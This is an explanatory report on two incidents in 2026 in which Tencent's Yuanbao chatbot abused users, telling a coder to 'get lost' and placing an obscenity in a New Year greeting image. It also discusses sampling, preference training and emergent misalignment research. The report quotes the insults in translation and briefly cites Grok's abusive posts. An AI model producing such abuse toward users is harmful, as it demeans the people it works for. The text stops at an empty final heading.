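# The Yuanbao insult incident of January 2026: what Tencent's chatbot said, why it may have said it, and what followed

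## What is Yuanbao, and what did it say to the user?

In early January 2026 Yuanbao, an AI assistant made by the Chinese internet company Tencent, insulted a user who had asked it to fix some code. The user posted screenshots on RedNote, the social platform known in Chinese as Xiaohongshu. Tencent apologised in the comments and blamed a rare anomaly in the model's output.

### The product and its models

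Tencent, which makes video games and runs the messaging app WeChat, launched Yuanbao in May 2024 as a general-purpose chatbot. Users type a request in ordinary language and get back an answer, a draft, code or an image. They can use Yuanbao in its own app or inside WeChat, which more than a billion people in China use every month.

Yuanbao's text comes from one of several models, either in Tencent's own Hunyuan family or from the Chinese startup DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 model had made headlines around the world in January 2025 because it seemed to match American rivals at a fraction of the cost. Fortune reported in February 2025 that selected Yuanbao users could send a question either to DeepSeek or to "Hunyuan Thinker", Tencent's own reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Tencent promised that having two reasoning models would make the writing "more 'human'".

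Yuanbao briefly led Apple's chart of free apps in China in March 2025, soon after the DeepSeek option arrived, according to *It’s HAL out there*, a South China Morning Post story republished by the Malaysian paper The Star. That story is also the fullest account of the January incident. Advertising also helped Yuanbao reach the top, with 281 million yuan spent in 27 days, according to a headline of 4 March 2025 in *腾讯元宝*, a running list of Yuanbao news on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

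By December 2025 Yuanbao ranked third among China's consumer AI apps. In the second week of that month, the research firm QuestMobile counted 155 million weekly users for Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and 81.56 million for DeepSeek's own app, so Yuanbao had fewer than 81.56 million. The ranking covers stand-alone AI apps, according to *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻* by the Securities Times reporter 吴 (2026). It presumably misses people who use Yuanbao inside WeChat or the dozens of other Tencent services that now include it, such as QQ Music and Tencent Meeting. According to The Star, Yuanbao has tens of millions of daily users, and there had been no earlier reports of it insulting anyone in a conversation. In August 2026 Tang Daosheng, the head of Tencent's cloud division, wrote that competitors had done well on human-like manner and voice, but that Yuanbao could still catch up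 by giving accurate and current answers from reliable sources, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯汤道生：元宝仍然有很大的赶超机会* (2026).

Tencent changed the Hunyuan models substantially before and after the incident. 吴 reported that the company rebuilt the Hunyuan research team during 2025 and tied its work more closely to Yuanbao. Tencent released a preview of a new generation, Hy3, in April 2026 and added it to several products. 郑 (2026) reported in *腾讯为何致歉？* that Hy4 followed in November. Anyone who selects Hunyuan in Yuanbao today and enters the same coding request is therefore probably testing a different model from the one running in January, so repeated polite answers would prove little about the original model.

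### How a chatbot produces a reply

Judging Tencent's explanation requires a rough idea of how such an assistant produces text. It uses a language model, a program that repeatedly predicts the next token from the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word, and in Chinese often one or two characters. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand or more, a probability of coming next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the result, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 random picks.

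Write *c* for everything that stands before the reply and *t₁, t₂, … tₙ* for the tokens of the reply. The chance of getting exactly that reply is then a product:

P(t₁ … tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so if an odd token comes up early, it stays in the text and affects every later prediction. Odd tokens do come up when a chatbot writes enough replies. If the Chinese word for "get lost" had a one-in-a-million chance of opening a reply (an invented figure), it would open about ten replies in every ten million, and a product of Yuanbao's size would produce that many replies within days.

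The *c* in the formula is the context, all the text the model takes in before it writes. In a chat, the context begins with the system prompt, standing instructions from the operator that users normally don't see. The messages so far from both sides come next, including any code the user has pasted in. When someone asks for a seventh change to the same piece of code, the six earlier requests and answers are usually in the context, and they all affect the probabilities. In a very long chat, the software may cut or shorten the oldest part. Many chatbots also let users add lasting preferences or a character for the assistant to play, and these go into the context too.

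The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text written mostly by people, such as books, web pages, code and forum arguments. Plenty of that text is rude, and a model that has only been pretrained will continue a quarrel as readily as any other text. In post-training, the later stage, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own attempts, until a helpful and polite answer is by far the most likely response to a user's request. Post-training doesn't erase what the model learned before, so insulting replies still have a small probability.

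Chatbots usually have an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's text before or while the user sees it and can block or replace it. The filter may be a simple list of banned words or a second model trained to recognise abuse. None of the news reports on the incident describes Yuanbao's own system prompt or filters, so this account covers only how chatbots generally work.

### What the user asked, and what came back

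The user, who went by the handle Jianghan, made a routine coding request. The code was for a website, according to Li (2026) in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, published by the news site EyeShenzhen. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) gives the most specific description of the task, saying that Jianghan wanted working code to fix an emoji or sticker feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks.

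In Business Insider's translation, one reply called the request "stupid" and told Jianghan to "get lost". It also contained a little real technical advice, "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself." A plugin is a ready-made add-on. The Star uses "dumb" instead of "stupid" and quotes another retort, "Can't you debug it yourself?" Li quotes the longest hostile passage in English. It begins with "Why are you so annoying?", likens the user to "a pain in the ass" who wastes other people's time every day, and ends with "Get lost now!"

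All of these are translations, and much of the difference between them probably comes from the translators. TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, has "can't you fix it yourself?" where The Star has "debug". A later retelling, Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), has "adjust". The Chinese verb 调 can mean "adjust" or "debug", so these are most likely three translations of one line. Wallstreetcn also quotes "Stop wasting others' time", which matches the complaint in Li's longer passage.

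The worst translation of the insults is also the most informative. An investor site carried a 5 January report by Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, in raw machine English. It calls Yuanbao, whose name means a gold or silver ingot, "Tencent ingots", and lists the insults as "force something," "change yourself," "demand from SB," and "go away." The third was very likely SB需求, something like "fucking stupid feature request". SB is the usual internet abbreviation of 傻逼 (*shǎbī*), a vulgar word for an idiot, and 需求, the ordinary Chinese word for a demand, is also what software teams in China call a feature request. "Stupid" and "dumb" are both cleaned-up versions of the phrase.

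"Force something", which means nothing in English, is what a translation program produces when it translates 事逼 one character at a time. 事逼 is a crude word for a person who makes endless trouble over trifles. It would also explain the "jerk" in TechNode's list and perhaps Li's "pain in the ass". "Change yourself" must be "change it yourself", and "go away" is presumably 滚, which most translators render as "get lost". These Chinese phrases are reconstructed from the English, not quoted from the screenshots. If they are right, English-speaking readers saw milder insults than the user who had asked about double-clicks did.

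Jianghan reported two outbursts within two hours, which is frequent for something Tencent later called low-probability. The reports don't specify which lines came from which outburst, and they omit the messages in between. Jianghan said the prompts did nothing to invite the outbursts and contained no prohibited words, sensitive topics or special characters. Ruling out special characters makes sense because strange strings of characters are one known way to make a language model behave erratically. Li reports the added claim that the prompts contained no inappropriate language, so Jianghan was also denying having been rude first.

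### Dates and evidence

Jianghan published the post on Friday 2 January 2026. According to The Star, Tencent replied in the comments on Saturday 3 January. The post was gone by the morning of Monday 5 January, but the reports do not say whether Jianghan or the platform removed it. Business Insider still found copies of the screenshots on RedNote on Tuesday 6 January.

*Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, has a different date, 4 January. It gives no day for Tencent's reply, so it is no reason to move the reply from the 3rd. *Incident 1382* in the AI Incident Database, a public registry of AI failures, dates the incident to 2 January. That is the day of the post, and the conversation may have taken place earlier, since no report dates it.

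The screenshots alone are weak evidence. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser and take a picture of the result. They can just as easily ask a chatbot to play a foul-tempered programmer and then crop out the request. Jianghan also supplied a screen recording, which makes edited text harder to pass off as real. It does less to rule out a hidden request, because a recording can start after the request was made.

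Tencent's answer is better evidence than either. The company holds the logs of what its system produced and had a strong commercial reason to announce a forgery if it had found one, so its admission that its model wrote the insults is hard to doubt. Tencent also stated that nothing the user did had provoked them, even though blaming the user would have been a convenient excuse. But that finding rests on a log check that only Tencent carried out.

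Some people on Chinese social media suspected that a human had typed the replies. According to Zhitongcaijing, people had already suspected in December 2025 that an employee was writing Yuanbao's replies on social platforms, because they seemed so personable. Tencent answered then that the model alone produces everything labelled "content generated by AI". In January it again denied that a human had written the replies, citing the logs. This denial serves the company, so it deserves less weight than the admission. But the only evidence for a human author in the reports is the tone of the replies, which a language model trained on human text can produce on its own.

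The news stories go back to one post and one comment beneath it, so their number adds little to the evidence. Li's article shares two sentences word for word with the South China Morning Post's, TechNode credits the Chinese site IThome, and the summary in the OECD entry is machine-written. The AI Incident Database lists only one report, from Business Insider. The South China Morning Post belongs to Alibaba, whose Qwen app competes with Yuanbao. The newspaper discloses this, and its account is no harsher than the others.

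Reports also disagree about how many people were involved. TechNode wrote that "multiple users" had shared screenshots and recordings of the abuse. In a February report on a second case, an insult in a New Year greeting image, Wallstreetcn also wrote that "some netizens" had received the January insults. The South China Morning Post, Business Insider, Li and Zhitongcaijing all describe one person. This is more likely, because the lines TechNode quotes are recognisably Jianghan's, and no report names a second user or describes a second piece of code. The plural may come from translation, since 用户 can mean "a user" or "users". Several people may also have reposted the same images after the original disappeared.

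### What the record leaves out

The largest gap in the coverage is the full conversation. Li writes that the post included a screenshot of it, but neither Li's article nor the others reproduce it. Without it, we can't tell how many times Jianghan had asked for changes, whether the bug was fixed, how long the context had grown, or what it contained just before the first insult. The pasted code might have included irritable comments, for example, possibly written by someone other than Jianghan.

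The reports also don't name the model. Yuanbao offered Hunyuan and DeepSeek, which different companies trained on different data, so a fault in one may not exist in the other. Tencent's apology mentioned only "the model", which leaves it unclear which one was involved, though some discussion of the case seems to assume it was Hunyuan, Tencent's own model. The reports also don't specify whether Jianghan was using the app or the version inside WeChat, or had given the assistant any lasting instructions about its manner.

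Almost nothing is public about Jianghan beyond the handle. Business Insider and the other reports call Jianghan a user, and none says that Jianghan was a professional programmer. The request to "modify and beautify" code, as a machine translation of Zhitongcaijing words it, could have come from a professional or an amateur.

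## What did Tencent's investigation find, and did the insults stop?

Tencent does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation. Six weeks after Tencent announced it, Yuanbao put an obscenity into another user's New Year greeting, and the company apologised again. No later insult had made the news by early December 2026, though that is only limited evidence that the problem was fixed.

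### The January statement

Tencent's only public account in January was a comment under Jianghan's post. Zhitongcaijing quotes most of it in machine-translated English. Tencent apologised and said it had checked the logs. It said the insults were "unrelated to user operation", that there was "no manual response", and that this was an abnormal, low-probability output. It said it had also begun an internal investigation and "optimizations" to prevent a repeat.

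Jianghan posted on Friday, and on Saturday Tencent replied with a comment that both announced an investigation and called the fault a "low-probability anomaly". The investigation can't have produced that description, so Tencent either based it on a first look at the logs or assumed it. Business Insider wrote that an anomaly had "likely" caused the episode, but the other translations don't include that qualification.

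Tencent plausibly checked its logs, but it published no entries from them. A chatbot's server log typically records the time of each request, the account, the model version, the input and the output. Publishing the entries for the two outbursts would have supported Tencent's claim and shown which model was running. Privacy was not much of an obstacle, because Jianghan had already posted the conversation on RedNote.

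Tencent's claim about the user is less clear, because the translations differ in meaning. "Unrelated to user operation" means that the user's actions didn't cause the response. In Li's version, Tencent confirmed that "the user did nothing wrong to trigger this response", which only clears the user of blame. Someone who asks for ten revisions in a row has done nothing wrong, but those requests may still have triggered the response.

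Tencent's staff could tell from the log whether Jianghan had provoked the insults by swearing at the assistant or telling it to play a rude character. To find the cause, Tencent would have to run the same conversation through the same model several thousand times and count the insults, then repeat the test without the earlier requests or without the pasted code. If the insults came just as often, the removed part could be ruled out as the cause. This would take perhaps a day for a company with access to the model, but none of the reports mentions such a test.

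Taken literally, the causal version is wrong, because one of the insults told Jianghan to use a plugin for the emoji feature, which shows that the reply depended on the request. Tencent presumably meant that the user wasn't to blame.

Gizchina's *China Mobile Pulse* (2026), a roundup mostly about phone sales, claims to report Tencent's explanation but contradicts it on this point. It says "repetitive user requirement changes" triggered the outburst, but no quoted version of Tencent's statement includes this. It also describes a project to improve text filtering and alignment (training that makes a model behave as its developers intend), which the other reports don't mention. It dates Tencent's reply to 4 January, a day later than The Star does. The writer may have merged a description of the conversation with Tencent's account of the cause. Repeated changes may still have been the trigger,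 but Gizchina is poor evidence that Tencent had found this.

### How improbable was it?

"Low-probability" could refer to Yuanbao as a whole or to Jianghan's conversation. The claim is very plausible for Yuanbao as a whole, since tens of millions of people use the assistant every day and one of them had complained in public. Tencent gave no figure to support it, such as a count of abusive replies in a week of logs.

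For Jianghan's conversation the claim looks doubtful, because there were two outbursts in two hours. Suppose that every reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being an insult, whatever came before it, and that a user gets 40 replies in two hours. Both figures are invented. The chance of exactly one insult is then about 40 × 10⁻⁶. The chance of two is about

(40 × 39 / 2) × (10⁻⁶)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is less than one in a billion. For every user who got two insults there would be roughly 50,000 who got one. Yet the only case that came to light was a double.

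So the two insults were almost certainly connected. Something about Jianghan's session made insults far more likely there than elsewhere. It could have been the length of the conversation, the pasted code, a lasting instruction on the account, or the first insult itself, if it was still in the context when the model wrote the second. Even if Tencent is right that such replies are rare across Yuanbao, a person who repeated Jianghan's session might have seen one quite often.

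### Why Tencent had to rule out a human author

A company doesn't normally need to announce that its chatbot's replies came from a chatbot. Tencent did, because people had already been asking.

Yuanbao also answers people in public. 吴 reported that Tencent had built it into the comment sections of WeChat's publisher accounts and its video service, among other places. The replies that aroused suspicion in December 2025 had drawn attention for their "emotional value", a Chinese internet phrase for making someone feel cared about. Zhitongcaijing reported that people suspected an "editor shift", presumably a machine translation of a phrase for the employee on duty at a company's social media account. Tencent's assurance at the time applied to every reply with the AI label.

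When Yuanbao insulted Jianghan a few weeks later, a bored or angry employee was already a familiar explanation. That would have been much worse for Tencent than a faulty model, because an employee who typed "get lost" into Jianghan's chat would have been reading a private conversation and abusing a customer. If the text carried the usual label, both the label and Tencent's December assurance would have been false.

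Logs are good evidence of whether a person typed the insults, and better evidence on this question than on the others. When a model writes a reply, the system can record which model ran, when it started, how many tokens it produced and how long it took. A reply typed by a person would enter the chat by some other route, leaving a request with no matching model run. Speed is also a clue, because a chatbot often produces dozens of characters a second, far more than anyone can type. If Jianghan's screen recording caught the insults as they appeared, it might show which it was without Tencent's help, but none of the reports describes the recording in that detail.

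The employee theory also has a practical problem, because somebody would have had to pick Jianghan's debugging session out of millions of chats and intervene twice.

A log records the text that went into the model and the text that came out, but explaining why the model gave those words a high enough probability to come up requires experiments on the model. The system may not record the random numbers used in sampling. Without them, nobody can reproduce the exact reply, only estimate how often similar ones occur. Tencent could have let an outside auditor read the logs, but the reports mention no auditor.

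Tencent's December answer also covered only labelled text. Gizchina reported that all AI responses "now" carry the label, implying that it was new, but according to Zhitongcaijing the label existed in December. None of the reports say whether it is visible in Jianghan's screenshots. It is also unclear whether Tencent's apology, which came from Yuanbao's official account, carried one. Business Insider attributes the apology to "the chatbot", probably as a loose way of referring to the account.

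### The investigation

TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reported that Tencent was conducting a "targeted investigation" and had promised technical upgrades to prevent similar incidents. Tencent did not say who was running the investigation, when it would end or whether the result would be made public.

A useful result could have been short. It would name the model, describe what in the context made the insults likely, and give their frequency before and after the fix. The last part is simple to test. Say that Jianghan's conversation had produced an insult once in every 1,000 runs. After the fix, Tencent runs it 3,000 times and gets no insult. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of such a clean result would be

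(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so Tencent could be fairly confident that the rate had fallen.

No findings from Tencent's investigation seem to have become public. DoNews's running list of Yuanbao news, which extends to October 2026, includes both apologies but no findings. Tencent may well have finished the work and kept it internal. Li quoted an industry analyst outside the company who speculated that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data. This was the most specific explanation anyone proposed in January.

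### The New Year greeting

The second insult came on Lunar New Year's Eve, 16 February 2026. The timing was bad for Tencent. DoNews had reported at the start of the month that the company was giving away 1 billion yuan in "red packets", small holiday gifts of cash, to draw people to Yuanbao.

A man in Xi'an was using the app to make a greeting image. According to Wallstreetcn, which has the fullest account, he gave it about five commands, changing the request each time because he didn't like the result. He said he had used no prohibited words or suggestive expressions. The early images contained nothing offensive. In the last one, the app replaced the blessing "Happy New Year, may your career be smooth" with a phrase that appears in Wallstreetcn's English version as "Your mother is a X".

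TechNode gives the insult as "Your mom [expletive]". The Chinese was probably 你妈个X, with X replacing a crude word for the female genitals. If so, it is a stock obscenity that people shout in traffic and isn't meant literally. It is also cruder than most of the insults Jianghan got, and it appeared on a picture meant for friends or relatives.

Tencent replied under the post, as it had in January. It apologised and said it had looked into the matter and found that the model had produced an abnormal output while processing a multi-turn dialogue, in which each request builds on the ones before. It said it had "urgently corrected" the problem. The story reached the national technology press on 25 February, nine days after the image.

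As in January, the evidence is a user's post and the company's admission, and the admission is the stronger of the two. The reports don't reproduce the user's five commands, so outsiders can't check that they were harmless. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*, an entry in the incident monitor that also covers the January case, adds that the insult violated the man's personality rights, including his portrait rights. That may mean he had given Yuanbao a photograph of himself to work from. But the entry is a machine-written summary, and it also says Tencent acknowledged similar past issues, which neither Wallstreetcn nor TechNode reports.

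### How an insult gets into a picture

Image generators do better with long, exact descriptions, but people type short requests such as "make it more festive". So a language model often expands the request into a full description of the picture before passing it to the generator. If the picture should contain writing, the description has to include the words.

*PromptEnhancer* (2025), a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a separate language model that does this rewriting. The team first trained it on 485,119 examples, each containing a short request, a passage of reasoning and a good rewrite. In the second stage, the model wrote several rewrites of each of about 50,000 further requests. An image model drew a picture from each rewrite, and a scoring model rated how well the picture matched the original request. High scores made the rewriter more likely to produce similar descriptions.

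The scoring model checks 24 points, two of which are whether text in the image is accurate and whether it is where the user wanted it. A rewriter that replaced a blessing with an insult would score lower for inaccuracy, so this training does discourage what happened in Xi'an, but only because the insult doesn't match the request. None of the 24 points is about offensive language. The training requests are also single short prompts, most of them derived from captions of existing pictures, whereas the man in Xi'an was on about his fifth correction.

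Tencent has also built a single model that reads a request, writes out its reasoning, rewrites the request and then produces the image. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), by Tencent's Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, describes a language model with over 80 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, to which the team added the ability to interpret and generate images. The model writes text as any language model does but makes images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Its context can hold the conversation, finished images and edits together, so it can use the first four requests and their images when responding to a fifth.

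In either design, an insult can get into a picture the same way it gets into a chat. While the language model writes the image description, sampling picks an unlikely token and the rest of the phrase follows. The description then specifies a greeting image with an obscenity on it, and the image generator draws those characters like any others.

The fault was probably in the language model rather than the drawing stage. Image generators often misspell words or invent characters, but these errors usually produce gibberish. A correct, idiomatic obscenity in place of a blessing looks much more like a choice of words.

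The design Yuanbao used that night is not public. Tencent developed both systems, so the app may have been running one of them. But neither technical paper describes Yuanbao's set-up, and the news reports don't name the image model. If Yuanbao had a separate rewriter, the model that insulted the man in Xi'an may have had little in common with the one that insulted Jianghan.

### Two explanations

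In January Tencent didn't say under what circumstances the fault occurred, only that it was rare and that the user hadn't caused it. In February it said the fault occurred in a conversation of several turns. That is slightly more useful, because people can test it. If the multi-turn conversation was the problem, the man's last request should have produced a clean image in a fresh chat.

"Abnormal output during a multi-turn dialogue" describes when the model failed, but not why. Most useful chats have several turns, and nearly all of them pass without an obscenity, so the description doesn't explain why this conversation went wrong when millions of similar ones didn't.

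Jianghan's session was also a series of changes to one piece of work, as far as the reports describe it. Both Wallstreetcn and TechNode mention the January insults in their February stories. If the long exchange caused the problem both times, Tencent's January claim that the insults were unrelated to "user operation" needs correcting, because sending repeated requests is a user operation, even though the user did nothing wrong. Tencent is not reported to have connected the two cases or revised its first explanation. Two cases are also weak evidence of a shared cause, particularly since a chat about code and a request for a picture may have gone through different models.

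Tencent described the fixes as vaguely as the causes. An "urgent" correction made within nine days probably did not involve retraining the model. Operators can act faster by blocking certain words in the description sent to the image generator, changing the system prompt, or showing the model fewer of the earlier turns. These measures can work, but they do not change the model's underlying tendencies. The optimisation Tencent announced in January had not prevented this insult, perhaps because it covered only text or only code, or was still under way.

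### Since February

DoNews lists no later case of Yuanbao insulting people, and neither Tencent nor the press seems to have mentioned one by early December 2026.

Public records of such events are very incomplete, however. The AI Incident Database's *YuanBao* page lists only the January incident, even though the February one was in the national news. Most people who get a rude reply probably close the app or show the reply to a friend. A third insult would also have been less newsworthy than the first.

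Chance could account for some of the silence as well. Two cases became public in the 21 months from Yuanbao's launch in May 2024 to the February insult. Had they kept coming at that average rate, with no improvement whatever, the probability of hearing of none in the next nine and a half months would be

e^(−2 × 9.5 / 21) ≈ 0.4.

By that reasoning, the lack of further reports means little. But the two cases occurred within seven weeks of each other, which may mean that a fault appeared around the turn of the year. If so, and if Tencent had not fixed it, more reports should have followed in the spring. Their absence suggests that something changed.

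That change may have come from a new model rather than a repair. Tencent replaced its Hunyuan models during the year, starting with the Hy3 preview on 23 April, and a new model can be free of an old fault even if nobody found the cause.

In March, Tencent added eyes to Yuanbao's logo, making it look more like a person. On 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on an earnings call that the company had substantially cut spending on Yuanbao. The app had fallen short of Tencent's original expectations, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026), and Tencent now aimed to improve what the app could do instead of adding users.

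Tencent had plenty of money for AI. 东方财富网 reported from the same call that the company's capital spending in the third quarter, mainly on infrastructure such as data centres, was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Lau was much happier with WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI product for office work, whose revenue over the previous seven days was equivalent to more than 500 million dollars a year. Neither report of the call mentions the insults.

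## How can a model trained to be polite insult someone?

Post-training doesn't erase the rude text that a model learned in pretraining, so Yuanbao could always have produced an insult. But under most of the sampling settings published for Hunyuan and DeepSeek models, a polite model almost never opens a reply with an insult by chance. Something must have made the insult likely at that point in Jianghan's conversation.

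### Where the words came from

A language model learns to predict its training text, including the rude parts. Regulars on programming forums sometimes rudely tell beginners to read the manual, and programmers use comments in source code to curse bugs, deadlines and whoever wrote the previous version. Developers filter out some abuse, but they cannot remove all of it from trillions of words.

Jianghan's insults resemble this kind of text. The complaint that the user wastes other people's time "every day", as Li translates it, makes little sense from a chatbot but would be natural from a programmer whose colleague keeps changing the specification. "Can't you debug it yourself?" is a typical forum answer, and the probable SB需求 also contains software jargon. So the model was probably imitating an exasperated programmer, a character that would have appeared many times in its pretraining data.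 We can't identify a particular source text from the wording.

### What politeness training changes

One common method of post-training is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The developer collects pairs of continuations for the same prompt, a preferred one *y₊* and a rejected one *y₋*, and adjusts the model to reduce

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more probable than it was and the rejected text becomes less probable. The formula does not reward the model for losing the ability to write the rejected text.

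In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what this training does inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first found components that push the model towards swear words, then trained it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extreme abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the training had barely changed the model's parameters. It had made the swearing components less active without removing them, and the researchers could switch them back on.

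Before the model was trained to be polite, its most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. After the training, "work" was most likely, followed by "art" and then the swear word.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Toxicity scores fell from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25, but quietening the swearing components accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Nearly half the units moved slightly towards toxicity, but the others had a larger combined effect.

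The experiments used small models and prompts that strongly encouraged swearing. A commercial assistant goes through far more post-training, and a request to fix a double-click does nothing to encourage swearing. So the experiments support the claim that the ability to swear survives training, but they don't show how often a product like Yuanbao would do it.

Chatbots normally err by being too mild. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit posts about climate change, a subject people get angry about. The models either replied to each post or continued it as if they were its author, and a classifier labelled the emotion in the result. Most of the output was calmer than the original post. When Google's Gemma replied to angry, disgusted, fearful or sad Reddit posts, more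 than half of its replies were neutral.

There were exceptions, since 21% of Gemma's replies to disgusted posts came out as angry, but an angry reply about the climate is not an insult to the reader. The models also generally expressed stronger anger and fear when they continued a post than when they answered one, so some of the calm seems to come from the role of answering. By Jianghan's account, Yuanbao had no angry message to respond to.

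### How unlikely is an insulting first word?

Before it produces probabilities, a language model gives every token a score, its logit. The software converts the logits *z* into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

*T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature widens the differences between scores, so the model picks the most likely tokens more often, and a high one narrows those differences.

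Suppose that "get lost" is a single token and scores 15 logits below the best polite opening, a gap invented for illustration. At temperature 1, the model would produce the insult about 3 times for every 10 million times it produced the polite opening (e⁻¹⁵). At temperature 0.7, it would produce the insult about 5 times for every 10 billion (e^(−15/0.7)).

Operators usually discard unlikely tokens as well. In top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens.

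Yuanbao's settings are not public, but some settings for related models are. Tencent (2025) recommends temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for its small open Hunyuan models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, NVIDIA lists temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for people who run the model themselves. DeepSeek ran an earlier version, V3-0324, at temperature 0.3 on its own website and app, according to a copy of that version's model card. For Tencent's April 2026 model, Tencent recommends temperature 0.9 and top-p 1.0, which discards no tokens, according to *Hy3 preview*, vLLM's guide to running the model.

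| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Insult relative to polite opening, before any cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open Hunyuan models | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 in 10 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, run by users | 1.0 | 0.95 | 3 in 10 million |
| DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek's own app | 0.3 | not given | 2 in 10²² |
| Hy3 preview | 0.9 | 1.0 | 6 in 100 million |

With top-p at 0.8 or 0.95, the insult in this example cannot be chosen. It would survive a cut at 0.95 only if it and all the less likely tokens together held more than 5% of the probability. Since each has a probability of at most 3 in 10 million, that would take more than 160,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 129,000.

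Tencent's settings for the small Hunyuan models support a stronger conclusion that doesn't depend on the invented gap. If the software first keeps the 20 most likely tokens, as common programs do, and then applies top-p 0.8, a token survives only if those ranked above it hold less than 0.8 of the probability. That leaves more than 0.2 for the token and those below it. Unless the token ranks first, at most 19 tokens share that amount, and none of them is more likely than the token itself. Its probability is therefore more than 0.2/19, or about 1%.

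So if Yuanbao used these settings, the first token of the insult had at least a 1% chance of being picked. Anyone who sent the same message again with the same context would have had at least that chance of getting the same hostile opening, which makes two hostile replies in two hours much less surprising. In the example, the context would have had to shrink the gap from 15 logits to about 3, which at temperature 1 multiplies the odds of the insult by about 160,000.

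Yuanbao may have used looser sampling settings. With Hy3's settings, a service that wrote ten million replies a day would pick that token about once every two days. Chance could then produce an insult in some conversation, but would be very unlikely to produce two in the same one.

Setting the temperature far too high doesn't explain the insults either. At temperature 2, the insult's probability relative to the polite opening rises to about 1 in 1,800, but every other unlikely token becomes more likely too. If 100,000 other tokens also scored 15 logits below the polite opening, together they would be 55 times as likely as the polite opening, and the reply would be gibberish, whereas Yuanbao's insults were fluent and on topic.

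### From one hostile word to a tirade

A model trained to be polite is unlikely to start an insult, but once it has started, more abuse becomes likely. In ordinary text, "get lost" is usually followed by more abuse rather than a helpful explanation of a double-click handler, and the model has learned that pattern.

Take a hostile reply of five tokens and invent some probabilities. The first token has a 1% chance. With that token in the text, the next four have chances of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The chance of the whole reply is

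0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0034,

or about 1 in 300. If every token had kept the 1% chance of the first, it would be 1 in 10 billion.

Politeness training may also be weakest once a reply is under way. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that alignment training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its output. The training therefore works largely by producing a good beginning, which then leads to a good reply. If the beginning goes wrong, less of the training applies to what comes next.

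A reasoning model could go wrong even earlier, in the reasoning it writes before the answer. Yuanbao offered such models, and apps often let users read this reasoning. If Jianghan had reasoning mode on, the recording might show where the tone changed, but no report mentions it.

### Contaminated training data

Li's analyst guessed that the model picked up its language from programmers' notes. This is almost certainly true of pretraining, but nearly every language model that can program was trained on rude comments. The guess therefore explains the vocabulary of the January insults, but not why they appeared in one conversation out of millions.

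Rude programmers' notes among the examples used in post-training would be a more serious fault, because those examples teach the model how an assistant answers. Asking for code is one of the most common uses of a chatbot, so many people should then have received similar insults. Only one such person is known. A man in Xi'an also received a greeting image containing a street obscenity, but that did not come from programmers' notes.

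A few stray notes would probably not change a model's general character. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Mild general misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. They caution that these are not lower limits, since deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares.

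### A faulty update or system prompt

Operators often change a chatbot's model and system prompt, and any change can go wrong. A system prompt is part of the context of every chat, so if a bad one were the cause, we would expect many unrelated users to complain within hours and the complaints to stop suddenly when the operator reversed the change. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made abusive posts after a change to its instructions.

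Yuanbao's case looks different. The known January screenshots come from one person, although tens of millions of others use the assistant every day, and Tencent announced no reversal. A change that reached only a small share of users would fit this evidence better. Companies commonly test new versions that way, and a test could explain why Jianghan saw two insults while almost everybody else saw none. However, there is no direct evidence of a test, and for this explanation to hold, something similar would have to have happened again in February.

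### Narrow training with broad effects

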